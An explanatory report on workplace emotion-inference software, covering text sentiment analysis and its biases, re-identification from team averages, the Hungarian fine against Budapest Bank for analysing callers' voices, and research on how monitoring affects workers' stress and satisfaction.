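Sarcasm is the best-known difficulty. A program that counts positive words would give a high score to "Great, another reorganisation. Just what we needed." A current language model would almost certainly recognise the sarcasm. It would have more trouble with "Lovely work as ever, Tom", which is normally praise but would be sarcastic if Tom had just lost the firm's biggest client. Mimecast acknowledges that sarcasm, humour, industry jargon and changing slang cause errors. It points out that younger people now use a skull emoji for laughter, so "that demo" followed by a skull could mean the demonstration was very funny or a disaster.

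Professional politeness is harder to deal with. Someone who writes "Thanks for the quick feedback! Happy to redo the slides tonight" may be content, resigned or furious, and would probably write the same thing in each case because the job requires it. Better software cannot determine which emotion the sender feels, because the message does not contain that information.

Dialect can cause errors that affect particular groups. In African American English, a stressed "been" can place an event well in the past, so "We been told them scanner's broke" may mean that the team reported the fault long ago. An annotator who does not know the dialect may read the message as careless or angry, and software trained on those labels would repeat the mistake, as it would if annotators misread faces from an unfamiliar culture.

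People who write in a second language face a similar risk. A Spanish speaker who writes "I expect your answer today" may mean "I hope to hear from you today", because *esperar* means both "to hope" and "to expect". If the software reads such sentences as curt, a multinational's Madrid office will look more irritable than its London office. Software can also flag the choice of language itself. Aware's help page describes an option that does this for languages outside a permitted set, on the grounds that companies consider their use an anomaly that needs examination.

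Workers also write differently when the boss may be reading. "Really excited about the new direction!" under a director's announcement is weak evidence of excitement. More workers may now know that their messages could be read, because New York has required employers who monitor email or internet use to give written notice since May 2022. Green (2026) writes in *Employee listening* that whether the New York law covers software that analyses Slack depends on what the software collects.

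Some workers will respond by moving their complaints elsewhere, which distorts the average. Suppose seven members of a channel score +1 and three score −2, on a scale from −2 to +2, so the average is 0.1. If the three unhappy members stop trusting the employer and move to a private group on their own phones, the average rises to 1, which would look to the employer like a sharp improvement in morale.

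Anna Tavis, who chairs New York University's department of human capital management, thinks surveys are worse. She told Green that they are one-time snapshots made very inaccurate by noise, and she expects data from communication systems to replace much of what they do. Surveys do have these faults, and workers may not answer candidly. But Robin Erickson of The Conference Board, a business research organisation, argues that surveys still matter because they let workers describe their own experience.

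### Deducing one person's mood from a team average

Employers can reply that they look only at groups. In Human Resources Director's *Can AI really measure how your employees feel?*, Ani Huang of the CHRO Association, which represents the personnel chiefs of large multinationals, thinks that software that detects tension within a team may have real value, and that the legal and ethical exposure lies in software that reports on individuals and informs decisions about them. Averaging also makes the scores more reliable because random misreadings tend to cancel out, though it doesn't remove misreadings that everyone's messages share, such as those caused by politeness.

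But Huang also hopes the technology will detect when someone needs help before their situation gets very bad. A team average cannot do that unless someone identifies the person, and then averaging no longer protects anyone's anonymity.

In a small team, a manager may be able to work out one person's score from the team average with simple arithmetic. Suppose the software gives each person a score from −2 to +2 and shows the manager only the average. In March a team of five averages 0.6, so the scores add up to 3. In April one member, Dana, is on leave, and the other four average 1.25, so their scores add up to 5. If those four had the same scores in both months, Dana's score in March was 3 − 5 = −2, the lowest possible.

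The manager has to assume that the others' moods did not change. If their average in March was 1, their scores added up to 4 and Dana's was −1. Any error in the assumed average produces an error four times as large in Dana's estimated score, so the result is a rough guess. It would still be enough to make a manager think Dana was unhappy.

A manager can calculate one worker's exact score from the averages of two groups that differ only by that worker. If *A* is the average for *n* people, and *B* is the average for the same people without Dana over the same period, Dana's score is *nA* − (*n* − 1)*B*. If Dana is the only team member with at least ten years' service, the manager could get both figures by looking up the average for the whole team and the average for members with under ten years. Mimecast's *Understand both sentiment and toxicity of Slack messages* advertises reports that customers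 can split by tenure and department. If the averages are taken over messages rather than people, the manager also needs the number of messages in each group, which Aware displays.

Microsoft warns customers of Viva Insights, its software for analysing how employees work, that someone who can compare averages for overlapping groups may be able to identify a specific person. One remedy is to hide results for small groups, and an older version of Microsoft's *Privacy considerations for Viva Insights* gives five as the default minimum. That rule would hide the April average for Dana's team, which covers four people, but it would not protect a team of six. If all six average 0.5 and the five without Dana average 1, both figures are visible, and Dana's score is again 3 − 5 = −2. Even if the software rounds averages to one decimal place, the result is off by at most 0.55.

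Microsoft also uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that one person's presence makes little difference to them. On a scale from −2 to +2, one person's score moves the average of 600 people by less than 0.01, which a little noise can hide. In a team of six, one person can move the average by up to 0.67, and noise large enough to hide that would also hide most changes in the team's mood. The method therefore protects people best in units that are too large for a line manager to act on.

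Group scores can also harm workers without identifying them. Mimecast suggests using the sentiment indicator to find "groups that may not trend close enough to your company's desired indicator". An employer could respond to a warehouse shift's low score by replacing its supervisor or cutting its overtime, which would also affect the workers who were content.

### What messages do reveal

Software can identify the subject of a message, and often the writer's stated opinion, much more reliably than the writer's feelings. In one of Aware's sample messages, the writer responds to a return-to-office plan by asking whether the leadership really thinks it will work and refusing to come back. The writer clearly opposes the plan, but could be angry, frightened or enjoying the argument.

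Analysts disagree about whether the software can explain a change in mood. Keyia Burton of the research firm Gartner told Green that sentiment analysis can flag a drop in a team's tone but cannot show whether workload, a manager or a reorganisation caused it. Forrester's analyst claims that newer models can reveal the causes. They can when workers write the causes down. A language model can extract and count a reason such as "The new rota means I can't collect my daughter", but it has to guess if nobody mentions the reason.

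The software is therefore best at finding explicit complaints, and the vendor has suggested ways to find them. Another page of Mimecast's *Aware* manual recommends a rule, under the heading "Labor Relations", to detect disgruntled employees. It flags messages that combine words about salary with toxic speech or negative sentiment. Mimecast says this can show companies how hourly-paid staff feel about conditions such as pay, and help to avoid burnout and conflict. The older help page extends the rule to words about layoffs and proposes another, "Leadership Shaming or Gossip", which looks for executives' names in negative messages.

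The salary rule would probably flag "Our pay is terrible. Let's all ask for a raise on Monday." Even if the writer were calm and the label wrong about their emotion, the employer would still have found someone trying to organise colleagues. In the United States, federal law protects most private-sector employees who discuss their pay with each other, but a worker who suspects that such messages reach management may decide not to write them.

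The emotion label hardly matters in some of the suggested rules. The help page has one rule for positive or neutral messages that mention Black Lives Matter and another for negative ones. An employer who used both would collect every message that mentions the movement, whatever its tone. One sample message is from a worker excited about joining a protest.

Objections based on accuracy give workers little protection against software used to find critics, because software that identified topics and opinions perfectly would be better at finding them. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work does not help either, because it does not cover written text, although the Platform Work Directive and California's 2026 ban do.

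Employers may also combine messages with other records. Twenty-six Meta employees allege that the company scored their productivity using keystrokes, screen content, messages and email, and used the scores to choose whom to lay off in 2026. According to Human Resources Director, a federal judge declined to stop the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case. The employees' allegations do not depend on whether Meta tried to infer emotions.

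## Voice analysis at Budapest Bank

Budapest Bank ran software on recordings of customer-service calls to identify angry callers. It used the results to decide which customers to call back and to rate the staff who had taken the calls. In February 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority, NAIH, decided that the bank had broken the GDPR and fined it 250 million forints (about €650,000).

The authority learned of the software while handling another case. It opened its own investigation in 2021 because the bank's privacy information did not make the analysis clear, according to *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). NAIH wrote this summary of the decision, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, republished it.

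### From a recording to a ranked list

The bank recorded every customer-service call, and each night the software analysed the new recordings. It searched for keywords from a list and estimated the speaker's emotional state. It also measured silences, people talking over each other, and the speed, volume and tone of speech, according to Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), a law firm's commentary on the bank's practice from May 2018 to September 2021.

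The software then sorted callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Senior employees chose from the list which customers to call back. The results stayed attached to each recording for 45 days, during which staff could replay the call. The bank argued that the system held no identifiable personal data, but each call had a number that linked it to a customer.

NAIH's *Annual report 2021* says that the bank also used the analysis to assess its customer-service staff's work. The bank's stated purposes were quality control, preventing complaints, keeping customers and making staff more efficient. Lewis Silkin reports that the bank analysed employees' voices to measure their performance, without any system of protections for them.

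People at Budapest Bank reviewed the software's ranked list and chose the callbacks. Article 22 of the GDPR has a special rule for significant decisions made solely by automated means. Lewis Silkin's lawyers understood NAIH to have found automated decision-making because the ranking influenced the people choosing, and they doubted that this was right. But NAIH did not find that the bank had infringed Article 22. It found that the bank had broken the GDPR's ordinary rules, so having a manager review such software's output is not enough to make its use lawful.

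### What the bank told callers and staff

The bank's privacy notice mentioned quality control and complaint prevention but gave no meaningful information about voice analysis. The bank admitted that it had not told callers about the AI, saying this would have made the introduction to each call too long. Callers also had no technical means of objecting. The bank had known about both problems for years and had decided it could not solve them, although its own documents claimed that it fully respected people's rights.

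Much less is known about what the bank told its staff. The authority ordered it to give employees appropriate information about the analysis and its exact consequences for them, which suggests that the bank had not. An agent who knows that calls are recorded for quality control has no particular reason to suspect that software estimates emotions from the recordings every night.

The GDPR requires an organisation to write a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. The bank's assessment acknowledged that the risk was high, partly because the system could profile or score people and have legal effects on them, but it proposed no real measures to reduce that risk. It listed notice and the right to object as safeguards, but neither existed in practice.

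### The balancing test

The bank did not ask anyone for consent. It relied on legitimate interests, another of the GDPR's six legal bases. In an opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) reiterates that no basis ranks above the others and that an organisation relying on legitimate interests must pass a three-step test.

1. The organisation identifies a legitimate interest, its own or a third party's. The interest has to be lawful, specific and real.
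2. It shows that the processing is necessary for that interest, which means that no less intrusive method would serve it reasonably well.
3. It weighs the interest against the interests, rights and freedoms of the people whose data it uses. What they could reasonably expect matters here, as do the possible harm and any safeguards. If their side weighs more, the organisation has no legal basis.

Budapest Bank named two interests, keeping customers and working more efficiently. Neither is improper, but the bank treated them as one. Calling an unhappy customer may benefit that customer, while rating an agent affects a different person in different ways. The bank should have applied the legitimate interests test to each interest separately.

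The bank simply asserted that the analysis was necessary. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR* (2022) reports that the authority stressed how poorly the software predicted emotions. The software's accuracy therefore mattered to the legal question of necessity, since a tool that often misjudges who is angry does little for a bank that wants to find angry customers. A bank could also ask callers whether they were satisfied, which is less intrusive and probably more accurate.

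The bank failed most clearly at the third step because it did not examine the effects on the people concerned. It also could not rely on the right to object as a safeguard, because people can only object if they know about the processing beforehand. A customer who rang at five in the afternoon would have had to object before that night's analysis. The authority also rejected the idea that an organisation can fall back on legitimate interests whenever no other basis fits. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, summarises this by saying that legitimate interests is not a "last resort".

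NAIH concluded that only informed and freely given consent could have justified the analysis. Another law firm's account, CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI voice*, treats this conclusion as a hint about similar systems and notes that NAIH did not rule AI analysis of calls unlawful in itself.

Consent could work for customers, because the bank could ask at the start of a call and still give the same service to anyone who declined. It is much harder to rely on for agents, since regulators doubt that employees can usually refuse their employer freely. If consent is the only possible basis and an agent's consent is rarely valid, a bank has almost no lawful way to infer emotions from its agents' voices. This conclusion follows from the authority's reasoning, though it does not appear in the published summaries. DLA Piper reports that the authority would accept emotion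 analysis only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the harm, such as some treatment of patients.

### The fine and the orders

The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. The bank could continue with the rest of the voice analysis if it informed people properly and let them object. It also had to limit the processing of employees' data to what was necessary.

A court later upheld the decision, according to Liber and Bereczki (2025) in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2026) reports that the fine was still the highest in Hungary under the GDPR as of May 2026. NAIH's fines in 2025 totaled 98 million forints, well under half the amount of this one fine. NAIH fined one employer, an electronics manufacturer, 7 million forints for filming employees during breaks in cafeterias and rest areas.

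### What a voice indicates

Vocal folds vibrate faster when they are tense, which raises the pitch of the voice, and pushing more air through them makes it louder. Slides that Szaszak (2019) prepared for Avaya, a supplier of call-centre technology, list a raised voice, vocal tension, faster speech and other sounds such as banging as signs that a caller may be frustrated.

These signs mostly indicate arousal, meaning how worked up a person is, and are much weaker evidence of whether the person is pleased or upset. A caller whose mortgage was just approved may sound as fast, loud and high-pitched as one who has just found an unexpected charge. Sadness, boredom and tiredness can all make a voice slower, quieter and flatter. Software that analyses only the sound can therefore separate agitated callers from calm ones much better than it can separate anger from delight. The caller's words help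 to distinguish these emotions, which is one reason to combine keywords with acoustic measurements, as the bank did.

Each sign also has causes unrelated to emotion. Callers raise their voices in a noisy street or on a bad line, and some people always talk fast. A pause may mean the caller is hesitating, looking for a bank card or waiting for the agent's computer to load. To correct for personal habits, the software would need samples of each caller's normal speech, and a customer who calls twice a year provides very little.

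### Actors and real callers

Accuracy figures for voice software depend heavily on the recordings used for testing. In the Berlin Database of Emotional Speech, a widely used collection from 2005, ten actors spoke everyday sentences as if they were angry, bored, disgusted, afraid, happy, sad or neutral. Its makers kept only the recordings whose emotion more than 80% of listeners recognised. Programs can label the emotions in these recordings with over 90% accuracy, but the test is easy because the makers had removed the recordings that people found ambiguous.

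Emotions are much harder to classify in spontaneous speech. In a 2024 contest linked to Odyssey, a speech-research conference, teams tried to sort podcast excerpts into eight emotional categories. The winning entry scored about 0.36 on macro-F1, the measure used in the virtual-reality experiment with faces. Guessing would score about 0.12. Leading entries in a similar contest a year later passed 0.4. These scores are not directly comparable with the Berlin figures, because the podcast test had one more category and used a stricter measure. A current commercial system might also do better on phone calls than the contest entries did on podcasts. But the gap is so large that a buyer can learn little from a vendor's accuracy figure without knowing what kind of speech the vendor tested.

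As with faces and messages, neither test measures what the speaker felt, since the Berlin labels record the emotion the actor was playing and the podcast labels record what listeners heard. This matters less for callbacks than for appraisals. A bank that calls back someone who only sounded angry wastes a few minutes, and at Budapest Bank an employee reviewed the ranking before anyone called. In an appraisal, the same mistake could give an agent a worse rating.

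### How a customer's voice becomes an agent's score

Even if a bank, out of respect for its staff, deleted everything they said before running the software, it could still evaluate them. The software would score callers for anger, and the bank could group those scores by the agent who answered.

Some of the measurements, such as silence and interruption, describe the conversation rather than one speaker. If the agent and the caller talk over each other, the software may record this as a sign that the caller is dissatisfied, but a manager could also read it as a sign that the agent was rude.

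Scores based on callers' anger are also unfair to agents who get the difficult calls. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of callers with complaints and 5% of callers with routine questions sound angry, no matter who answers. Anna takes 80 complaints and 20 routine calls in a week, while Péter takes 20 complaints and 80 routine calls. Anna will have about 25 angry callers and Péter about ten, so she will score worse even though they are equally good at the job.

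Some employers deliberately create such differences. *Legal Risks of Using AI Voice Analytics for Customer Service*, by Gesser, Skrzypczyk and colleagues, describes software that detects very upset callers so that the company can promptly connect them with experienced representatives. The best agents would then have the angriest callers. An employer could adjust for this by comparing agents on the same kind of call, or by measuring whether callers calmed down. But a caller may still stay angry because the bank's rules do not allow a refund, and the agent cannot change those rules.

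A company can therefore buy a tool to understand its customers and end up with ratings of its workers, without ever calling it staff monitoring. This has mattered more since the Budapest decision, because the EU later banned emotion recognition in the workplace but not the analysis of customers' emotions.

### Prompts during the call

Budapest Bank's software analysed calls overnight, whereas Cogito's tool, now owned by Verint, works during the call. At MetLife, it showed agents a speedometer icon when they spoke too fast, a coffee cup when they sounded tired, and a heart when it registered a need for more empathy.

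Live prompts have advantages for agents, who can see what the software has picked up and ignore it if it is obviously wrong. An agent in Budapest might not have known that there was a score at all. Advice to slow down is also based on speaking speed, which the software can measure directly. The coffee cup and the heart depend on the software's interpretation of how the agent sounds, and an agent who follows them is performing emotional labour to meet the software's criteria as well as to satisfy the customer.

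The prompts are no longer only advice when the employer counts them, as in the rankings the tool sent to supervisors. Agents then have a reason to avoid triggering prompts even when their own judgement is better. For example, an agent speaking to a recently widowed customer might slow down and leave long silences, and might want to ignore a prompt to sound more energetic.

In the United States, customers have also sued over call analysis. CUInsight's *Legal implications of using AI in customer call monitoring* describes a 2024 class action in which the plaintiffs allege that Navy Federal Credit Union let Verint intercept, record and analyse all customer calls without proper disclosure or consent. If they won, the credit union could presumably comply by telling callers about the analysis, which would not help the agents who take the calls.

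### The case for scoring every call

Employers have a serious argument for automated scoring because supervisors can listen to very few calls. BNP Paribas reports that its insurance subsidiary and its partners handle more than 20 million customer calls a year, and that reviewing a 15-minute call by hand took at least 30 minutes. If every call lasted 15 minutes, reviewing them all would take ten million hours, or the work of more than 6,000 people. *The value of voice*, a brochure from the speech analytics seller Aveni, puts the usual coverage at about 1% of calls.

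Judging agents on a small sample of their calls is unfair. Suppose an agent takes 800 calls a month and handles 10% of them badly, and a supervisor checks eight at random. The supervisor has a 43% chance of finding no bad calls and a 19% chance of finding at least two, which would suggest that the agent mishandles a quarter of calls or more. The agent's appraisal would depend largely on luck, and could also depend on whether the supervisor likes the agent, particularly if the supervisor chooses the calls.

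Scoring every call removes the luck of which calls are sampled, but not the software's errors. Suppose the software wrongly flags 10% of most agents' good calls, but 15% for an agent with an unfamiliar accent. If each agent handles 720 good calls a month, the one with the accent gets 108 wrong flags and the others get 72 each. Scoring more calls makes this difference look more reliable. A biased supervisor can be just as unfair, but an agent may get a different supervisor next year, while the software treats every call the same way.

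The sellers' evidence mostly concerns coverage and speed. Deloitte's *TrueVoice*, a brochure for a system that analyses emotion in calls, claims that the system is 60 times more likely to identify customer dissatisfaction than the previous process. Greater coverage alone could explain that. If reviewers checked 1% of calls and caught every dissatisfied customer in them, software that checked all calls and missed 40% of dissatisfied customers would still find 60 times as many. The figure also doesn't show how many satisfied customers the software flags as dissatisfied.

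An employer could test whether automated scores are fairer by having several trained reviewers score the same calls without seeing the software's results. The reviewers would judge whether the agent had handled the call well, which doesn't require knowing how anyone felt. The employer could then check whether the software agreed with the reviewers as often as they agreed with each other, and whether the software was equally accurate across agents' accents and kinds of call.

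Employers can also score every call without inferring emotions, by using software to transcribe the calls and check whether the agent gave the right information, explained the fees or solved the problem. NAIH's order prohibited Budapest Bank from analysing emotions but allowed it to keep searching for keywords if it followed the rest of the GDPR.

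## What monitoring does to workers

The Hungarian authority could fine Budapest Bank without measuring how nightly scoring affected its agents. Researchers have studied such effects, but only a few studies look at emotion inference, and they are small and rely on what people say about tools they have used or imagined. Research on electronic monitoring in general covers thousands of workers and measures stress, job satisfaction and performance, but it seldom involves emotion inference.

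### Workers with experience of the tools

Between June and October 2021, Roemmich and colleagues interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each. Six said their employer used software to infer their feelings: three customer service representatives, a teacher, a healthcare aide and a research associate. The other nine knew of ordinary monitoring, such as security cameras, and the interviewers asked them to imagine the same equipment detecting their emotions.

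The workers with experience of emotion monitoring gave examples. Software prompted one representative to smile more when it judged her insufficiently "perky". The teacher's employer analysed her voice and face during remote lessons, told teachers when they were not expressing themselves properly, and warned that they might not be rehired. At one call centre, an employee's appraisal included emotion data from a camera, which suggested that the employee was dissatisfied, and managers began to doubt whether this person was up to the job. A colleague of the healthcare aide felt forced to reveal her pregnancy to explain the negative emotions the software had reported. The employer told the colleague to improve or quit, and she eventually left.

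The last two stories are second-hand. Roemmich and colleagues also relied on workers' own answers to a screening questionnaire to identify who had experienced emotion inference, so nobody confirmed what each employer's software did. To reduce another source of bias, they recruited people who knew of monitoring in general, since an advertisement about emotion software might have attracted people who already objected to it. Interviews like these are good at uncovering kinds of harm, but interviewing six people cannot show how common the harms are or whether ordinary call recording would have caused the same worry.

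An audit manager among the other nine said her company had dismissed a woman without cause, and she thought emotion data would have helped it "build a case". She was only imagining the software, but managers would be the ones using it, and the workers feared they would use it this way.

For *Data on our minds*, an Institute for the Future of Work report, Moore, Barnard and colleagues (2024) surveyed a larger group of 380 employees with experience of what they call algorithmic affect management, in which employers feed data on workers' bodies and emotions into management software. Workplace Insight's *Emotion tracking tech in the workplace puts people's wellbeing at risk* reports that fewer than 10% thought the tools had improved their health, safety or wellbeing. About 45% disagreed, reporting more stress and unsupportive workplaces, which leaves a similar share who took neither side. Many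 described pressure to work faster and meet tighter deadlines.

These results are hard to apply to emotion inference alone. The tools in the report include headsets that measure brain activity, wearables that track fatigue and cameras with emotion detection. A driver with a drowsiness alarm and an agent whom software scores for warmth could both be among the 380. The survey also had no comparison group of similar employees without the tools. Firms that buy such products may push their staff hard anyway, so the deadlines might have tightened without the tools.

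In *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), 13 representatives at one call centre largely ignored the emotion classifier in their AI assistant. The researchers did not check this against logs of the representatives' activity. Agents have less freedom to ignore such a tool when supervisors use its prompts to rank them.

### Workers who imagined them

Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues surveyed 395 American adults for *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (2023). They recruited 289 as a sample matching the population by age, sex and race, and added 106 who were people of colour, transgender or non-binary, or had experience of mental illness. Each person rated 28 hypothetical cases in which an employer inferred emotions from speech and writing or from facial images, for purposes such as diagnosing mental illness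 early. Participants then described the benefits and risks they saw in their own words.

About 32% named no benefit to themselves. In an article for The Conversation, Nazanin Andalibi, one of the researchers, reports the most common worries: 51% raised privacy, 36% raised wrong inferences that an employer would accept without question, and 33% raised unjust employment decisions. These figures are probably underestimates, because people wrote their own answers and someone who did not mention privacy may still care about it.

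The hypothetical scenarios covered only purposes workers might welcome, which should have made respondents more favourable to the tools. Corvite and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite is also possible, since the idea of an employer diagnosing mental illness from video could have alarmed some respondents immediately. They did not claim that their respondents represented workers as a whole.

The researchers oversampled disadvantaged groups, so people who belonged to at least one of these groups made up much of the sample. This is the main reason they accounted for 71.7% of the respondents who saw no benefit, and the figure doesn't show that they are more sceptical. They also accounted for 79.4% of the 15.9% of respondents who named early detection of health problems as a benefit.

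In the patent applications that Boyd and Andalibi read, inventors claim benefits such as support for wellbeing and safer workplaces, but patents don't show that workers receive them. Many of the survey's respondents saw the same benefits, but only if the employer used the information to help staff. Buying a system that both supports distressed workers and informs dismissals does not commit an employer to using the information that way.

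Some respondents said they would refuse to work under emotion inference. Corvite and colleagues cite evidence that people generally act as they predict they would in hypothetical situations, but giving up a salary is much harder than saying one would. Others expected to stay and hide their feelings. One wrote of spending "a massive amount of energy masking even when alone in my office".

### Emotional labour with a second audience

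The American sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term emotional labour in 1979. In her account, employers can dictate how a worker appears to feel, but some of the worker's inner life, which she called an "inner jewel", stays out of reach. A cabin attendant who smiles at a rude passenger obeys the airline and also conceals what she thinks of him.

Roemmich and colleagues found that workers used emotional labour to protect their privacy. One teacher who disagreed with the lesson plans her employer had adopted controlled her face and lowered her voice so that the software would not detect her disagreement. An immigration officer, imagining the technology in use, feared that it would expose officers who disliked new policies but kept quiet about them.

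Software can check every conversation, not only the few a supervisor hears, so the worker never knows when it is safe to relax. She also has to think about how the software rates her as well as how the customer responds, and she may not know what the ratings are based on. A social worker in the study imagined having to watch her own reactions because of the software while trying to focus on a client in distress.

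Scoring can also affect what workers allow themselves to feel. A faked expression is enough for a customer who cannot tell it is fake, but a worker who believes that software can detect the real feeling has a reason to change the feeling as well. The teacher said she was not even permitted to have negative emotions at work, because her employer would investigate a bad day. Hochschild regarded estrangement from one's own feelings as an occupational hazard of service jobs, and a tool advertised as detecting real emotion would make it worse.

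Some workers have to make more of this extra effort than others. A Black customer service representative described staying cheerful with customers who refused her help once they saw or heard who she was, while her employer monitored the conversation for positivity. A colleague who never meets such customers can earn the same score with much less effort.

Workers bear these burdens whether or not the software is accurate. The evidence on faces suggests that the teacher's software often misread her, but she could not know when, so she had to manage her expression all day. More accurate software would burden her too, because it would make her feelings harder to hide.

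Employers can fairly reply that courtesy is part of many jobs and that they pay for it. Automated scoring might benefit workers who are good at emotional labour, which managers often overlook. But the software would have to account for how hard each conversation was, and a cheerfulness score does not. Two of the women in the study took pride in staying calm with racist customers or patients, and a manager would have to read or hear those conversations to see why.

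### Four decades of research on monitoring

Psychologists have studied electronic monitoring since the 1980s, and two meta-analyses pool much of their work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, a working paper by Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), combined 73 samples with 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction*, by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), combined 70 samples. Both drew their samples from the same literature, so they probably include many of the same studies.

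Both express results as correlations, where 0 means that monitored and unmonitored workers do not differ. The last column of the table converts Siegel and colleagues' results into the approximate chance that a randomly chosen monitored worker scores higher than a randomly chosen unmonitored one. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues | Monitored worker scores higher |
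|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | .19 | .11 | 56% of pairs |
| Job satisfaction | −.02 | −.10 | 44% |
| Performance | .05 | −.01 | 49% |
| Counterproductive behaviour | not reported | .09 | 55% |

Monitoring is therefore associated with slightly more stress, though the average worker would barely notice the difference. Both teams found that the overall effect on performance was too small to distinguish from zero. Ravid and colleagues did find a small gain of .11 when they looked only at performance of the assigned task. Melissa Wheeler of RMIT University in Australia, who examined a review of 57 studies, told Human Resources Director in *Is employee monitoring effective?* that the research does not support a general claim that digital surveillance raises performance.

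Counterproductive behaviour includes loafing, wasting the firm's resources and mistreating colleagues. Employers monitor partly to prevent it, yet monitored workers reported slightly more of it. Workers may be retaliating against an employer who seems to distrust them, or employers with more misconduct may monitor more closely. The correlation cannot show which explanation is right.

Ravid and colleagues estimated the range that contains 80% of the true effects of monitoring. For job satisfaction, the range is −.20 to .16, so monitoring makes workers less satisfied in some workplaces and more satisfied in others. Increased stress is the most consistent result in their analysis, with a range of .15 to .23.

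Laboratory experiments probably understate the problem. In Siegel and colleagues' data, the correlation between monitoring and stress was .00 in laboratories and .16 in workplaces. One laboratory study had undergraduates put wooden pegs into a box for five minutes, and their livelihoods did not depend on the task. The workplace studies may overstate the problem, because most compare workers who are monitored to different degrees, and stressful workplaces may be more likely to introduce monitoring. Only three of the workplace studies were experiments.

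Most of this research also predates current emotion inference. Half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier, and the workplace studies were concentrated in call centres. Ravid and colleagues class the monitoring of thoughts, feelings and physiology as the most invasive kind but note that few studies have examined it. They found a correlation with stress of .22 for monitoring of the person, such as by video or location, and .17 for monitoring of the task, which are too close to tell apart. Emotion inference may well cause more stress than call recording, but the meta-analyses do not show that it does.

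### Purpose, openness and control

Employers often defend monitoring by its purpose. In Ravid and colleagues' analysis, monitoring for appraisal, loss prevention or profit was associated with worse attitudes to work (−.20), while monitoring for administration or safety was associated with very slightly better ones (.05). Monitoring without a stated purpose brought no gain in performance. Monitoring for administration or safety was not clearly free of stress. Its estimated association with stress was .16, close to the estimates for other purposes, but the margin of error included zero. No study in the analysis measured stress under monitoring meant purely for workers' development.

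Siegel and colleagues found weaker evidence that the stated purpose of monitoring matters. Job satisfaction was lower when nobody explained the monitoring than when the employer gave performance as the reason, but the margins of error overlapped. Stress showed the opposite pattern. Stating the purpose of emotion scoring in a staff handbook is therefore unlikely to change much by itself.

Openness has a stronger effect on attitudes. Workers who were told more about the monitoring reported higher satisfaction (.38) and felt more supported (.37) and more fairly treated (.22). Ravid and colleagues had only two samples on openness and stress, too few to analyse. Openness might not reduce stress, since some stress comes from knowing about the software. One of Corvite and colleagues' respondents, who had several health conditions, expected that knowing she was being analysed would damage her mental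 health. An employer could avoid that effect by keeping the software secret, but would then lose any claim to informed consent and would face much angrier staff if they found out.

Control means that workers have a say in how and when they are monitored, for instance by pausing the analysis during a call. More control was associated with better attitudes (.24) and a stronger sense of fairness (.26). An individual agent is unlikely to get more control by asking, though a works council might. More invasive monitoring, which collects more kinds of data, singles out individuals or leaves them less control, was associated with worse performance (−.22). That estimate comes from six samples, and the true association could be close to zero. Adding emotion scores to existing call recordings makes monitoring more invasive in this sense, even though the employer records nothing new.

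In Siegel and colleagues' analysis, monitoring that gave workers feedback had a correlation of .27 with stress and −.31 with job satisfaction. Without feedback, the correlations were −.02 and −.10. This was the most surprising result, because employers usually present feedback as a benefit that lets workers see how they are doing. If a monitored worker who received feedback were paired with an unmonitored worker, the monitored worker would be the more stressed about 65% of the time. Performance targets were also associated with lower satisfaction.

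This result is directly relevant to live prompts in call centres, which are a form of feedback. It undermines the assumption that showing agents their scores makes scoring less stressful, but it does not prove that feedback causes the stress. Siegel and colleagues tested each feature separately, so studies with feedback may have come more often from real workplaces, where stress was higher anyway.

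### Safety, coaching and help with burnout

The best argument for monitoring workers' internal states is safety. Roemmich and colleagues interviewed a manufacturing team leader who worked among dangerous machinery and thought that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents. She also feared that the software would misread her face, as her colleagues already did. Moore and colleagues accept that fatigue monitoring can prevent accidents in high-risk industries. This claim is plausible and unusually easy to test, because an employer can compare accident rates with and without the tool, which surveys of workers' opinions cannot replace.

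Even a successful fatigue alarm would only weakly support emotion inference more broadly. A tired driver endangers people whether or not he is sad, and an alarm can detect closing eyelids without labelling his mood. Ravid and colleagues found a task-performance gain of .20 from administrative and safety monitoring, the largest for any purpose they studied, but that category includes tools such as police body cameras.

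Coaching software has more experimental support when it offers advice on the work itself. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research in which an AI assistant helped novice workers respond faster and more like the top performers, and customers' sentiment improved. In a telemarketing experiment by Jia and colleagues, the company randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 sales agents, who worked with or without a chatbot. Skilled agents gained most and reported more motivation, while less skilled agents reported stress and lower morale, so such a tool may not help the struggling staff an employer meant it for. Both experiments tested help with the conversation, which software can give without inferring how the agent feels.

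Of the 395 people in Corvite and colleagues' survey, 63 mentioned early help with burnout or illness as a benefit. One wanted earlier detection of cognitive decline. Their hopes depended on the employer responding with care. The same information can also work against a worker, as in the appraisal where managers treated apparent dissatisfaction as a sign of unsuitability.

Software that senses stress might help more if only the worker saw the results. *AdaptAI* (2025) tested an assistant that senses stress and gives its user advice during a task. Fifteen professionals, with an average age of 25, did identical tasks with and without the assistant and rated their own stress, focus and performance. Practice could explain some of any improvement, and the participants may have given kinder ratings because the assistant was meant to help them. A short test with 15 people can't show whether the assistant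 prevents burnout, which develops over months.

An employer also has to compare the tool with simpler ways of finding out who is struggling. The social worker in Roemmich and colleagues' study did not mind surveys about her feelings because she could choose whether to answer. She resented wellness schemes in which the employer told workers to look after themselves while pushing them hard for profit. If overwork is causing burnout, a manager can often see the overwork in the rota.

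### The missing experiment

No published field experiment appears to have isolated the effect of emotion inference. The studies of workers' experience have no comparison group, and the experiments in the meta-analyses mostly test other kinds of monitoring. The telemarketing experiment randomised AI help, which may cause stress for reasons unrelated to emotion inference.

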